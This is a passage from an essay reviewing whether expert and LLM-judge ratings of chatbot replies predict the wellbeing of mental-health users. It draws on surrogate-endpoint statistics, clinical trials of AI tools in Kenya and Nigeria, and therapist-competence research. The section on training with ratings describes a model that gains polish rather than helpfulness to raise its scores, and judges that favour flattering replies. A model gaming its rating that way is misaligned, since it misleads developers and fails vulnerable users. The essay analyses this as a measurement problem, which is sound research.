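The other common test needs many trials. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate to predict the effect on the outcome in the next trial. The usual summary is R², the square of the correlation between the two effects.

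*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that breast cancer patients with no detectable tumour left after pre-surgery drug treatment had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other serious events than those whose tumour was still detectable. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no detectable tumour left barely predicted its effect on these later events (R² = 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

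Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations, and each has a likely counterpart in chatbot use:

- Some patients have a better outlook from the start, so they do well on both measures whatever the treatment. So may chatbot users with mild problems.
- A treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as Model B did by costing people sleep.
- Doctors treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad, which can close the gap in survival. A person who gets a useless reply may give up on the chatbot and ring a friend, and end up no worse off than someone who got a good one.

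Some surrogate measures predict the outcome they stand in for. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, effects on survival without a recurrence predicted effects on overall survival well (R² = 0.85), and using the earlier measure lets researchers finish a trial in about half the time. But a recurrence is already a serious event for the patient and often a step towards death. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be the user's symptoms after a week, not a clinician's rating of the text.

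A good surrogate can become less predictive over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the tumour grew predicted survival almost perfectly across 10 trials (R² = 0.98), but in a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues attributed the drop to new treatments that patients could receive after their tumour had grown. Chatbots change faster than cancer drugs, so a link between ratings and outcomes found in one generation of models might not hold in the next.

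*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that neither Prentice's criterion nor the test across trials implies the other. The test across trials is often thought to be weaker because it doesn't require the surrogate to capture the whole effect of treatment. But a surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion within every trial and still be useless for forecasting, because its relation to the outcome varies too much from trial to trial. A surrogate can also forecast the outcome perfectly while failing Prentice's criterion, if treatments always change both measures by the same amount but through separate causal paths.

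Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the test across trials to products built on language models, treating each change to the product, such as a new prompt or model, as a trial. His example is an invented customer-support chatbot whose developer has a log of 200 past changes. Test scores account for 60% of the variation in the changes' true effects on customers, which would be impressive for a surrogate. Yet a developer who wanted at most a 10% risk of launching a change that helps nobody or does harm could use test scores alone to approve only 14% of changes and reject 6%. The developer would have to try the other 80% on real customers.

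To use this method for mental health, a developer would need a similar log that recorded, for each change, the difference in ratings and the results of a randomised comparison of users' symptoms. The OpenAI evaluations described earlier provide only the ratings.

Schultzberg also ran the method on real data from 183 tests in which the news site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings and the click measurements were both fairly precise, but differences in the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. This shows that a rating can be precise and still barely predict an outcome its users might care about. The result is a weak guide to ratings of chatbot replies, though, because headlines may attract more clicks by hiding the point.

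### Training on the rating

Developers can use ratings to evaluate a model's replies, but also to train the model by rewarding it for replies that score well. Ratings that predicted outcomes before this training can stop predicting them afterward.

Suppose a rating is the sum of how much a reply helps (H) and how polished it sounds (P):

rating = H + P

If H and P vary independently and by the same amount, the rating correlates with helpfulness at 0.71, which is higher than anyone should expect in practice. A reply rated one point higher is half a point more helpful on average. But training that raises a model's average rating by one point may not make its replies half a point more helpful. If polish is easier to learn than helpfulness, training may raise P by nearly a point and H hardly at all. It could even lower H, for example if people in distress give up on long, polished replies.

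The original check would miss this. The correlation between rating and helpfulness among the new model's replies could still be 0.71, because every reply has gained about the same amount of polish.

Using ratings to choose between existing replies is less risky than using them to train a model. The higher-rated of two ordinary replies is still likely to be the more helpful one, since nobody has adjusted either to suit the raters. Training produces kinds of replies that were rare or absent when researchers checked the link between ratings and outcomes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. The problem isn't inevitable, because users also benefit if the easiest way for a model to score better is to stop giving dangerous advice.

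Using an LLM judge for the ratings adds another source of error. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn that judges often give higher scores to long or flattering responses, so the model with the higher score can serve users worse. Schultzberg calculates an example in which a small bias reverses the ranking of two models. The new model gives good answers 2 percentage points more often than the old one, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer when the new model wrote it. As a result, the new model appears 0.25 points worse.

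Landesberg and Narayan propose getting the expensive measure for a small sample of replies, learning how the cheap scores convert into it, and checking the conversion again for each new model. They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The conversion they learned from one model held for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, and the check detected the failure. But their expensive measure was GPT-5's score, so the experiment shows only that researchers can calibrate a cheap judge to a costlier one. A deliberately unhelpful model is probably also easier to detect than one that has learned to please raters.

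A developer could do the same with people by following up a few hundred users of each new model and checking whether the ratings still predict how they fared. Schultzberg recommends a similar check after launch, in which the developer randomly picks some of the changes that score well and runs a full trial on each. Without these trials, the developer would not have the data to tell whether the scores still predict outcomes.

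### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

A benchmark can mislead when its assumptions are false. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) groups these assumptions by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions are about whether the test conversations resemble real ones, such as whether people describe their problem fully in one message. Researchers can test these by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens after the conversation, such as whether people act on the advice and whether the benchmark's score tracks their health. Testing these requires data from that later period, which even realistic conversations don't provide.

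The woman who wrote to CounselChat about her husband told strangers about her severe depression in her first message. We make a task assumption if we suppose that chatbot users typically do the same, and an outcome assumption if we suppose that she would contact a doctor if a reply asked who was treating her. Simulated conversations over many turns, like those that OpenAI and Transluce now use, can help us check the task assumption but not the outcome assumption.

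Raman and colleagues estimated how much each kind of assumption mattered in a 2026 randomised study by Bean and colleagues. In that study, members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical cases that doctors had written. The models did very well on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

| Source of the answer | Correct condition named |
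|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' full description | 95% |
| Model, given one message written by a user | 83% |
| Model, in a conversation with a user | 64% |
| User, after talking to the model | 34% |

Task assumptions account for 31 percentage points of the gap (the first two drops, of 12 and 19 points), and outcome assumptions account for the remaining 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could have closed only about half of the gap, and that only studying what people did could have revealed the rest.

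They caution that such a split depends on the order in which one removes the assumptions, but add that the total for the two task assumptions is the same whichever of them comes first. That is true as long as both come before the users' behaviour. Starting with the users could change the result considerably. Suppose users name the right condition 53% of the time when the model has given it (34 divided by 64), and never otherwise. With the model at its original 95%, they would be right in about 50% of cases. Outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 points of the gap and task assumptions for about 16.

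Raman and colleagues offer the even split only as an illustration from one study, and it is not a rule of thumb. In both orders, a large part of the gap would have stayed hidden however much the test conversations were improved. Even the 34% is not a health outcome, because the participants were solving written cases rather than deciding what to do about their own illness.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

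Two recent studies of AI tools for health workers collected expert ratings alongside other evidence about care. The larger, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. It randomly assigned 52 officers to use an AI tool and 51 to work without it. The tool, built on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit, offered advice and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

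The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in.

Expert physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and they rated those from the AI group higher. The AI group's odds of a better rating were 1.74 times the other group's for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. If half of the other group's treatment plans reached a given rating, about 63% of the AI group's would.

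Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably reversed because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's.

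The interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though it didn't rule one out. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A reduction of about a quarter, if real, would be well worth having from a tool that cost four US cents per patient.

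The trial also doesn't prove that the ratings were a bad surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer-screening trials in which advanced stage was, by design, a valid surrogate for death. On average, 76% of trials showed a significant effect on the surrogate, but only 37% showed one on deaths. So even if the ratings were sound, a single trial would often show a clear effect on ratings and an unclear one on patients.

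The ratings may still have overstated the improvement in care, because officers didn't always act on the advice. In 1,000 visits where the tool gave a red alert, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures cover only the most serious alerts, and officers may have treated milder suggestions differently. The experts considered 92% of the advice in these visits definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so poor advice can't explain most of the reluctance.

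Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better records may partly reflect better writing rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly or started treatment for high blood pressure. About 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, so better plans could have raised that figure only slightly.

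### Two groups of doctors in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared experts who had met the patient with experts who had only read about the patient. At two clinics in the city of Kano, community health workers examined each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

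The health workers reported that the tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians saw much less benefit. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

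Three academic doctors then reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients. They judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 points, from 63% to about 48%. The clinic physicians judged the same 59 patients and put the improvement at about 4 points, from a starting level of 93%. That improvement was not distinguishable from zero.

Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the clinic physicians had seen a high risk of harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions, so the patients were not typical. The physicians' estimate is also imprecise because it is based on so few patients.

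The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had prompted more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the clinic physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

Patients' recovery can't show who was right, because for ethical reasons nobody carried out the health workers' plans. Laboratory results offer a partial check, and they mostly support the clinic physicians. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection to their plans, but only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests from their plans, 30 of which were negative. Overall, the revised plans were no better than the originals at matching treatment to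 the patients who had these three conditions.

Health workers also did little to separate good advice from bad. They followed about a third of the model's suggested changes. Of the changes they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all suggested changes.

### From health workers to chatbot users

The Nigerian disagreement is a reason to be wary of ratings of single replies. The academic doctors had the health worker's notes, the physician's notes and the test results, and still disagreed with the people who had met the patient. Someone rating a chatbot's reply often has only one message from a stranger. They can judge whether "talk to your doctor" is good advice in general, but not whether this person has a doctor, can afford one or has already tried talking to one.

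The gap between advice and action probably applies to depression too. Clinical officers in Kenya had the tool on their screens and could often act on an alert by changing a prescription. A depressed person who is advised to seek treatment has to find it, book it and attend. A rubric that gives credit for suggesting professional help gives the same credit whether or not the person gets treatment.

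The size of the effects in Kenya does not carry over to chatbots that people use by themselves. A health worker stands between the tool and the patient and can ignore a reckless suggestion, but a chatbot user may be alone when they read one. The absence of serious harm from the tool in Kenya is therefore weak evidence about the safety of these chatbots. Chatbots could also have larger benefits. A kind and sensible reply may comfort a frightened person as they read it, while even a well-written care plan does nothing for an infection until someone acts on it. Some chatbot users would also have nobody to help them otherwise, whereas the patients in Kenya would have had a trained officer with or without the tool.

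Both studies also compared having an AI tool with not having one, so neither tests the better-model claim, which is about two models with different ratings. On a plot of effects on ratings against effects on outcomes, the Kenyan trial would be a single point, and the Nigerian study would not appear because it has no patient outcomes. Trials that measure chatbot users' wellbeing could add points, but only if experts also rate the replies.

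## Ratings of therapists' technique and how patients fare

Researchers who compare ratings of therapy sessions with patients' outcomes mostly rate adherence and competence. Adherence is how closely a therapist follows the treatment manual, and competence is how skilfully the therapist does so. A therapist who questions a patient's belief when the manual prescribes it, but does so accusingly, scores high on adherence and low on competence.

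### How observers score a session

The Cognitive Therapy Scale is the best-known scale for rating therapists' competence in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). An observer watches or listens to a session, or reads a transcript, and scores each of 11 items from 0 to 6.

| Item | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Agenda | Therapist and patient agree what to cover, then cover it |
| Feedback | The therapist checks that the patient has understood and asks how the session is going |
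| Understanding | The therapist grasps what the patient says and what they only hint at |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | The therapist is warm, genuine and confident |
| Collaboration | The two work as a team |
| Pacing | The therapist uses the time well |
| Guided discovery | Questions help the patient reach their own conclusions |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviours | The therapist picks the ones that matter most to the problem |
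| Strategy for change | The therapist has a coherent plan that suits the patient |
| Use of techniques | The therapist carries out the plan skilfully |
| Homework | The therapist reviews the last task and sets a useful new one |

The maximum score is 66. The first six items could apply to almost any therapy, and only the last five are about technique in the narrow sense. A therapist can therefore earn much of the "competence" score by being warm and well organised.

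Producing reliable scores takes a lot of work. Bjaastad, Gjestad and colleagues (2023) used a similar scale in a study of CBT for anxious children at seven public clinics in Norway, reported in *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*. They filmed every session and randomly chose 20% of the films, balanced between early and late sessions. Two experienced CBT therapists and two psychology students scored 181 of them. The team had recruited five students, but three of them gave scores that didn't match the experts' closely enough. When the experts rescored 26 of the students' films, reliability was 0.83 for adherence and 0.64 for competence.

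Both figures are far above the 0.09 to 0.30 that the Stanford team found for psychiatrists rating single chatbot replies. The Norwegian raters watched whole sessions of one treatment they all knew, and the students had passed a test of agreement with the experts.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The most cited one on this question is by Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010). It covered many kinds of therapy, mainly for adults, and found that neither adherence nor competence had an average correlation with outcome clearly different from zero. Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) looked only at CBT and found a stronger link for competence. Power and colleagues (2022) looked at all kinds of adult therapy and found mixed results, according to *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues,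 2024). The main source on children and adolescents is *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019).

| Meta-analysis | Therapies | Adherence and outcome (r) | Competence and outcome (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Many, mainly adults | 0.02 (32 results) | 0.07 (17 results) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | CBT only, 13 studies | No clear link | 0.38 for depression, 0.24 for mixed disorders |
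| Collyer and colleagues | Many, under-21s, 35 studies | 0.096 (29 results; confidence interval 0.058 to 0.134) | 0.026 (9 results; confidence interval −0.020 to 0.073) |
| Power and colleagues | Many, adults | No clear link | 0.17 in one analysis, no clear link in another |

A correlation of 0.096 accounts for just under 1% of the variation in outcomes. A child whose therapist follows the manual more closely than average has about a 53% chance of an above-average result, compared with 50% if adherence made no difference. (*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports the figure as a difference of 0.096 standard deviations, which would make the link about half as strong. It is a correlation.)

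Even this small link is uncertain. Collyer and colleagues left out unpublished work, and they estimate that the true figure would be about 0.07 if journals were moderately biased towards positive results. With severe bias, there might be no link at all. But they also entered a zero whenever a study reported "no significant effect" without giving numbers, which may have lowered the average.

The averages also mask a lot of variation in results between studies, and sometimes within one. *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs* lists a Norwegian study in which better delivery of a parenting programme predicted better parenting in one kind of analysis but not in simple correlations, and a Swedish study that found no link.

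### Why competence seems to matter more in CBT for depression

Webb and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between competence and outcome in the studies of depression, well above their overall correlation of 0.07. One plausible reason is that the Cognitive Therapy Scale was written for cognitive therapy for depression, so its items cover what that treatment's designers thought would help. A meta-analysis of many therapies combines scales of varying quality, and some of them may measure little that affects patients.

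The evidence for a stronger link is thin, though. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* notes that the 0.28 comes from five studies, only three of which were of CBT. It also describes a study by Kuyken and Tsivrikos in which more competent therapists had better results, but that study had only 69 patients and 18 therapists. With 69 patients, a correlation of 0.28 would have a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.48. Branson and colleagues later studied 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients with depression or anxiety in ordinary clinics, and found no overall association between competence and outcomes.

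The alliance, meaning the working relationship between therapist and patient, may also explain some of the link between competence and outcomes. In Webb's analysis, competence predicted outcomes less well in studies that took the alliance into account. A therapist who scores well for collaboration and warmth probably also gets on well with patients, and a correlation can't show whether the therapist's skill or the relationship helped them.

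### Routine care in Stockholm

Bergvall and colleagues tested ratings of both competence and adherence in two public psychiatric clinics, where 85 patients with depression or an anxiety disorder had CBT. Before treating anyone in the study, each therapist held a 45-minute session with an actor who played a patient with panic attacks and depression. Experts rated the therapist's competence in this session on a revised version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum score of 72 and a pass mark of 36. Other experts listened to each real patient's fifth session and rated the therapist's adherence.

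The patients' average PHQ-9 score fell from 14.6 to 8.8, and about half improved reliably on the main measure for their own disorder. But therapists with higher competence scores didn't have better results, and the few statistically significant links between adherence and outcomes were tiny (0.03 standard deviations).

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 23 of the 29 therapists went on to treat patients in it, averaging 3.7 each. With 23 therapists, even a correlation of 0.4 between their competence and their patients' average improvement would fall just short of statistical significance. Bergvall and colleagues warn that they could not reliably detect or rule out a link.

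Even ratings of whether a therapist used a technique can depend on who gives them. In the same study, patients and therapists both rated adherence over the whole treatment, and their ratings didn't agree at all (an intraclass correlation of −0.14). For how much therapists summarised what was said in sessions, patients gave an average of 3.3 out of 4 and therapists gave themselves 1.9. Observers, who heard only one session, gave 0.8.

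### Does technique matter?

It is tempting to argue that if ratings of technique barely correlate with outcomes, technique can't matter. The argument relies on five assumptions:

1. The ratings capture how the therapist usually works with that patient.
2. The therapists differ enough for any effect of technique to show.
3. Each extra point of skill helps about as much as the one before.
4. Patients don't affect the ratings.
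5. If a technique helps, patients who receive more of it do better.

All five are doubtful. Some of the doubts suggest that technique matters more than the correlations imply, but others suggest that it matters less.

Most studies rate very few sessions. In Stockholm, the observers heard one session out of a typical 18 or 19. A therapist might spend that session helping someone face a feared situation and do all the work on beliefs two weeks later. The formula for averaging raters also works for sessions. If one session had a reliability of 0.30 as a guide to the whole treatment (an invented figure), averaging the ratings of five sessions would raise reliability to 0.68.

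The narrow range of skill among therapists in trials also weakens the correlations. In Norway, each therapist completed two practice treatments that a supervisor had to approve, then received an average of 79 hours of supervision.

The effect of a narrow range is easy to work out. Take r as the correlation among all therapists, including careless and untrained ones, and u as the spread of skill in the trial divided by the spread among all therapists. If the relation is a straight line, the trial will find

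r in the trial = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With a true correlation of 0.40 and a third of the usual spread, the trial would find a correlation of 0.14. Rating one session with a reliability of 0.30 and measuring symptoms with a reliability of 0.80 would reduce this to about 0.07. Webb and colleagues found 0.07 for competence, so their result is compatible with a sizeable effect of skill. It is equally compatible with no effect, and I chose these inputs to show what is possible rather than what is likely.

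A narrow range of scores explains less in Stockholm, where competence ratings ran from 28 to 54 and a quarter of the therapists scored below the pass mark. It may matter more for chatbots, because the top five models in HealthBench-Psych were statistically tied. Differences that small are unlikely to predict much about how users fare, even if the benchmark measures something useful.

Skill may also matter only up to a point. Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, note that Branson's large study found no straight-line relation between competence and outcomes, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst. If that is right, ratings could be good for identifying bad therapists but nearly useless for ranking the rest. However, a tenth of 43 therapists is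 about four people, so the pattern could easily be chance. Collyer and colleagues cite a review in which programmes gained little more once staff delivered about 60 to 80% of the prescribed content. Bergvall and colleagues looked for a curved relation in their own data and found none.

A total score can also hide effects that cancel out. Collyer and colleagues describe a study of group counselling for young people in which encouragement from the therapist was associated with less anxiety, but challenging the young people was associated with more aggression. Both would count as doing the treatment properly in a single adherence score.

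### Patients who make their therapists look good

A patient who is getting better arrives with the homework done, has examples ready and helps plan the session. The therapist can then score well for homework, collaboration and pacing without being more skilful than a colleague whose patient stays silent. If observers rate the eighth session and researchers compare that rating with improvement since the first, part of the correlation may be due to reverse causation, in which improvement raises the rating.

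This makes technique look more important than it is, so it supports the sceptics. But patients can also bias the correlation in the opposite direction. A therapist may try more techniques with someone who isn't improving, in which case the heaviest use of technique will coincide with the worst results.

In 1990, DeRubeis and Feeley addressed the problem of timing by rating an early session of cognitive therapy for each of 25 depressed patients and looking only at how symptoms changed afterward. Patients improved more when the therapist had used concrete methods, such as asking for specific examples and examining the evidence for a belief. Later in treatment, patients who had already improved had better relationships with their therapists. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand found the same link between concrete methods and later improvement in another 25 patients in 1999. Strunk and colleagues applied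 the approach to therapists' competence with 60 patients in 2010, and early ratings again predicted later change.

These studies are the best correlational evidence that technique helps in depression, although their samples are small. Rating an early session stops later improvement from affecting the score, but a patient who was going to recover anyway may already be easier to work with in the second session, which could raise the score.

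The Stockholm role-plays deal with this more thoroughly, because every therapist faced the same scripted patient before meeting the real ones. But therapists may behave differently with an actor. Bergvall and colleagues know of two studies that compared competence in role-plays with competence with real patients, and both found only a weak association.

Chatbot evaluations that send the same message to every model have the same strength and weakness. No model scores higher because it got an easier user, but a model's reply to an invented message may not predict its reply to a real one well. Ratings of real conversations avoid this weakness, but a user who explains things clearly and follows every suggestion will make almost any chatbot look better.

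### Responsiveness

The psychologist William Stiles has argued since the late 1980s that correlations between technique and outcome can mislead even when researchers measure both perfectly. Good therapists are responsive, which means they adjust what they do to what the patient needs, so the amount of a technique each patient gets isn't random.

In a hypothetical example with three patients, Ana needs 2 reassuring remarks per session, Ben needs 5 and Carla needs 8. Each improves by 8 points on the PHQ-9 with the right number of remarks, and by 1 point less for every remark too few or too many.

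| Patient | Remarks needed | Improvement with the right number | Improvement with 5 remarks for everyone | Improvement with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The responsive therapist gives Carla four times as much reassurance as Ana, and the two patients improve equally. Across many such patients, whose results also vary for unrelated reasons such as work or sleep, the correlation between reassurance and improvement would be zero. Withholding reassurance would leave these patients an average of 5 points worse off, but a researcher might conclude from the correlation that it does nothing.

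The correlation could even be negative. If people like Carla also recover more slowly for other reasons, the patients who get the most reassurance will improve least.

The example also shows a problem with scoring therapists by how much reassurance they give. The responsive therapist and the one who treats everyone alike both average 5 reassuring remarks, but the responsive therapist's patients do better. A rubric that awards a point whenever a chatbot validates the user's feelings has the same flaw. Experts who judge whether the reply suits the message can do better, but only to the extent that the message shows what the person needs.

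Real data contain hints of this. Collyer and colleagues cite a study in which closer adherence went with worse outcomes among patients with little motivation, but made no difference among motivated ones. Dagnan and colleagues compared two treatments for depression in adults with intellectual disabilities, behavioural activation, which helps people do more rewarding things, and guided self-help. They found that the link between session quality and later depression differed between the two treatments. They suggest that in guided self-help, which should need little from the coach, careful goal-setting and hard work to keep someone engaged may be signs that the person is struggling.

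That explanation is appealing, but the result it explains is fragile. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and the confidence interval for the difference between treatments barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.24). The paper's text also states that lower quality went with better outcomes in guided self-help, but its results table appears to show the opposite.

### How to test the responsiveness argument

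Critics can fairly object to the responsiveness explanation that if a positive correlation shows that technique works, and a zero or negative one shows that therapists are responsive, then no correlation could count against technique.

Near-zero correlations would be evidence that the technique does little if therapists fell short of what patients need by random amounts. If the technique helped, the patients who got too little would then do worse, and the correlation would be positive. This doesn't hold if the errors are systematic. A therapist who gave every patient half of what they need would produce a negative correlation, because Carla would get more remarks than Ana but would be 4 short of what she needs, while Ana would be only 1 short.

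Another objection to Stiles's argument is that competence scales already allow for responsiveness. Observers using the Cognitive Therapy Scale rate whether the plan suits the patient, not how many techniques the therapist used. The argument therefore explains weak results for adherence better than weak results for competence. It still partly applies to competence, because an observer who hears one session may not know enough about the patient to judge what suits them.

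Better study designs can settle some of this. Researchers can measure what patients need before treatment and check whether those whose treatment matches their needs improve more. They can also assign the technique at random, so that patients who need it more are no more likely to receive it. In the example, a trial that randomly assigned some patients to receive the right amount of reassurance and others to receive none would show the 5-point difference that the correlation did not show.

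Such trials are hard to run with human therapists, who can't easily stop responding to the person in front of them, but much easier with chatbots. A developer could instruct a model to offer more reassurance to a random half of its users for a month and then compare the two groups' symptoms, provided that neither version withheld help from people in danger. Recording how distressed users were at the start would also show who benefited. This would directly test the better-response claim.

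### A chatbot on the therapists' scale

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, August 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes an attempt to score a chatbot as if it were a therapist. It covers *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues. Sixty-five students with mild to moderate problems, such as worry or perfectionism, each had one 30-minute CBT session by text with a language model. A second model tracked the time and prompted the first to move on to each new phase.

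Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The chatbot reached 40 points, the usual threshold for adequate competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The chatbot scored higher than the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but lower on specific ones such as finding the patient's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to the person.

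The overall gap was 0.30 standard deviations, but it depended on which human studies the team used. Against the six studies they judged high quality, the gap was 0.08 and could easily have been due to chance. Against five of medium quality, the chatbot scored 0.52 higher. No human therapist took part in the new study, so the chatbot and the humans had different raters and different patients. The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot, and they used a scale designed for recordings rather than text. A difference of two points out of 66 could reflect stricter marking as easily as weaker therapy.

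Even if the gap is real, it predicts only a small difference in how much patients improve. The highest correlation in the meta-analyses is 0.38. If all of it were due to competence causing improvement, which is a generous assumption, patients whose therapists scored 0.30 standard deviations lower would improve by about 0.11 standard deviations less, or roughly half a point on the PHQ-9. With Webb's figure of 0.07, the difference would be a tenth of a point.

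It is also unclear whether either correlation applies to a chatbot. Both come from people treating people, usually over many sessions. A human therapist who shows empathy in a recorded session may also remember the patient's sister's name and notice when the patient looks exhausted, which may also help the patient. A chatbot can get the same empathy score without doing either. Two sessions with the same score may therefore lead to different outcomes depending on who or what delivered them, which would violate Prentice's criterion. Herbener told PsyPost that observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness, which probably also depends on the patient's expectations and the relationship.

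The spread of scores may be more useful than the average. A developer could read the sessions that scored well below 40 and find out whether the model had missed something or the student had given it little information. That would help improve the chatbot, but it still wouldn't show that the low-scoring sessions helped people less.

Other comparisons on the same scale have had different results. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) describes a survey in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees preferred a human therapist's session to a chatbot's, but they read only one transcript of each. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in a larger and better-controlled test, reported in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. They work with Limbic, a company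 that sells software to guide a language model's clinical reasoning. In the test, 227 people had a live session with an ordinary model, a model with Limbic's software or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which was which, and they rated the models with the software higher than both the ordinary models and the therapists.

The people who had the sessions gave the AI and the human therapists statistically indistinguishable ratings, although the clinicians had scored the AI higher. The clinicians may have noticed skills that would help patients later, or they may have given high scores for qualities that patients don't feel.

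Limbic also reports on 8,920 people who used its app in ordinary life. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the software recovered over roughly ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. Recovery rates are closer to an outcome than any competence score, but users were not randomly assigned to different levels of exposure. The software is most active during structured therapy sessions, so the people with the most exposure were also those who kept doing structured therapy. They may have been more motivated or less ill, and some users were also seeing a human therapist. Switching the software on for a random half of users would show how much of the 19-point gap it caused.

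## Common factors against specific techniques

Ratings of how closely therapists follow a treatment manual barely correlate with how patients fare. One possible reason is that the manual's procedures aren't what helps patients. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1930s, and the answer affects what an expert should look for in a chatbot's reply.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he had a panic attack on a train last month and has driven to work ever since. One reply tells him that many people feel this way and teaches him a breathing exercise. Another explains that avoiding trains keeps him afraid of them, and suggests that he ride one stop tomorrow, stay on even if his heart races, and repeat the trip every day. A clinician trained in CBT would probably score the second reply higher because it describes exposure, in which people repeatedly face what they fear. Whether it would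 also help him more depends partly on why therapy works.

### Two explanations of why therapy helps

Exposure is a specific technique, meaning a procedure used in only one kind of therapy. People who emphasize such techniques think each one acts on a particular cause of the problem. For example, people with panic disorder often take a racing heart or dizziness as a sign that they are about to collapse. A therapist may ask them to run on the spot or spin in a chair to bring on these sensations, so they learn that nothing terrible follows, which a kind conversation about their childhood doesn't teach them. People who hold this view expect exposure to work better than other therapies for panic, but they can accept that several therapies work equally well for other problems.

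The rival view stresses common factors, which most therapies share, such as empathy, the expectation of help and a good working relationship. Saul Rosenzweig suggested in 1936 that therapies have similar results because they work through what they share (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019, *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*). He compared them to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo declares that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Lester Luborsky and colleagues used the phrase again in 1975, after their review of trials comparing therapies found few clear differences.

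The psychologist Bruce Wampold developed the fullest modern version of the common factors view, the contextual model. In his account, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The patient has a genuine relationship with someone who cares. They gain hope from an explanation of their problem and a plan for dealing with it. And they do something healthy as part of the tasks of therapy, such as seeing friends again.

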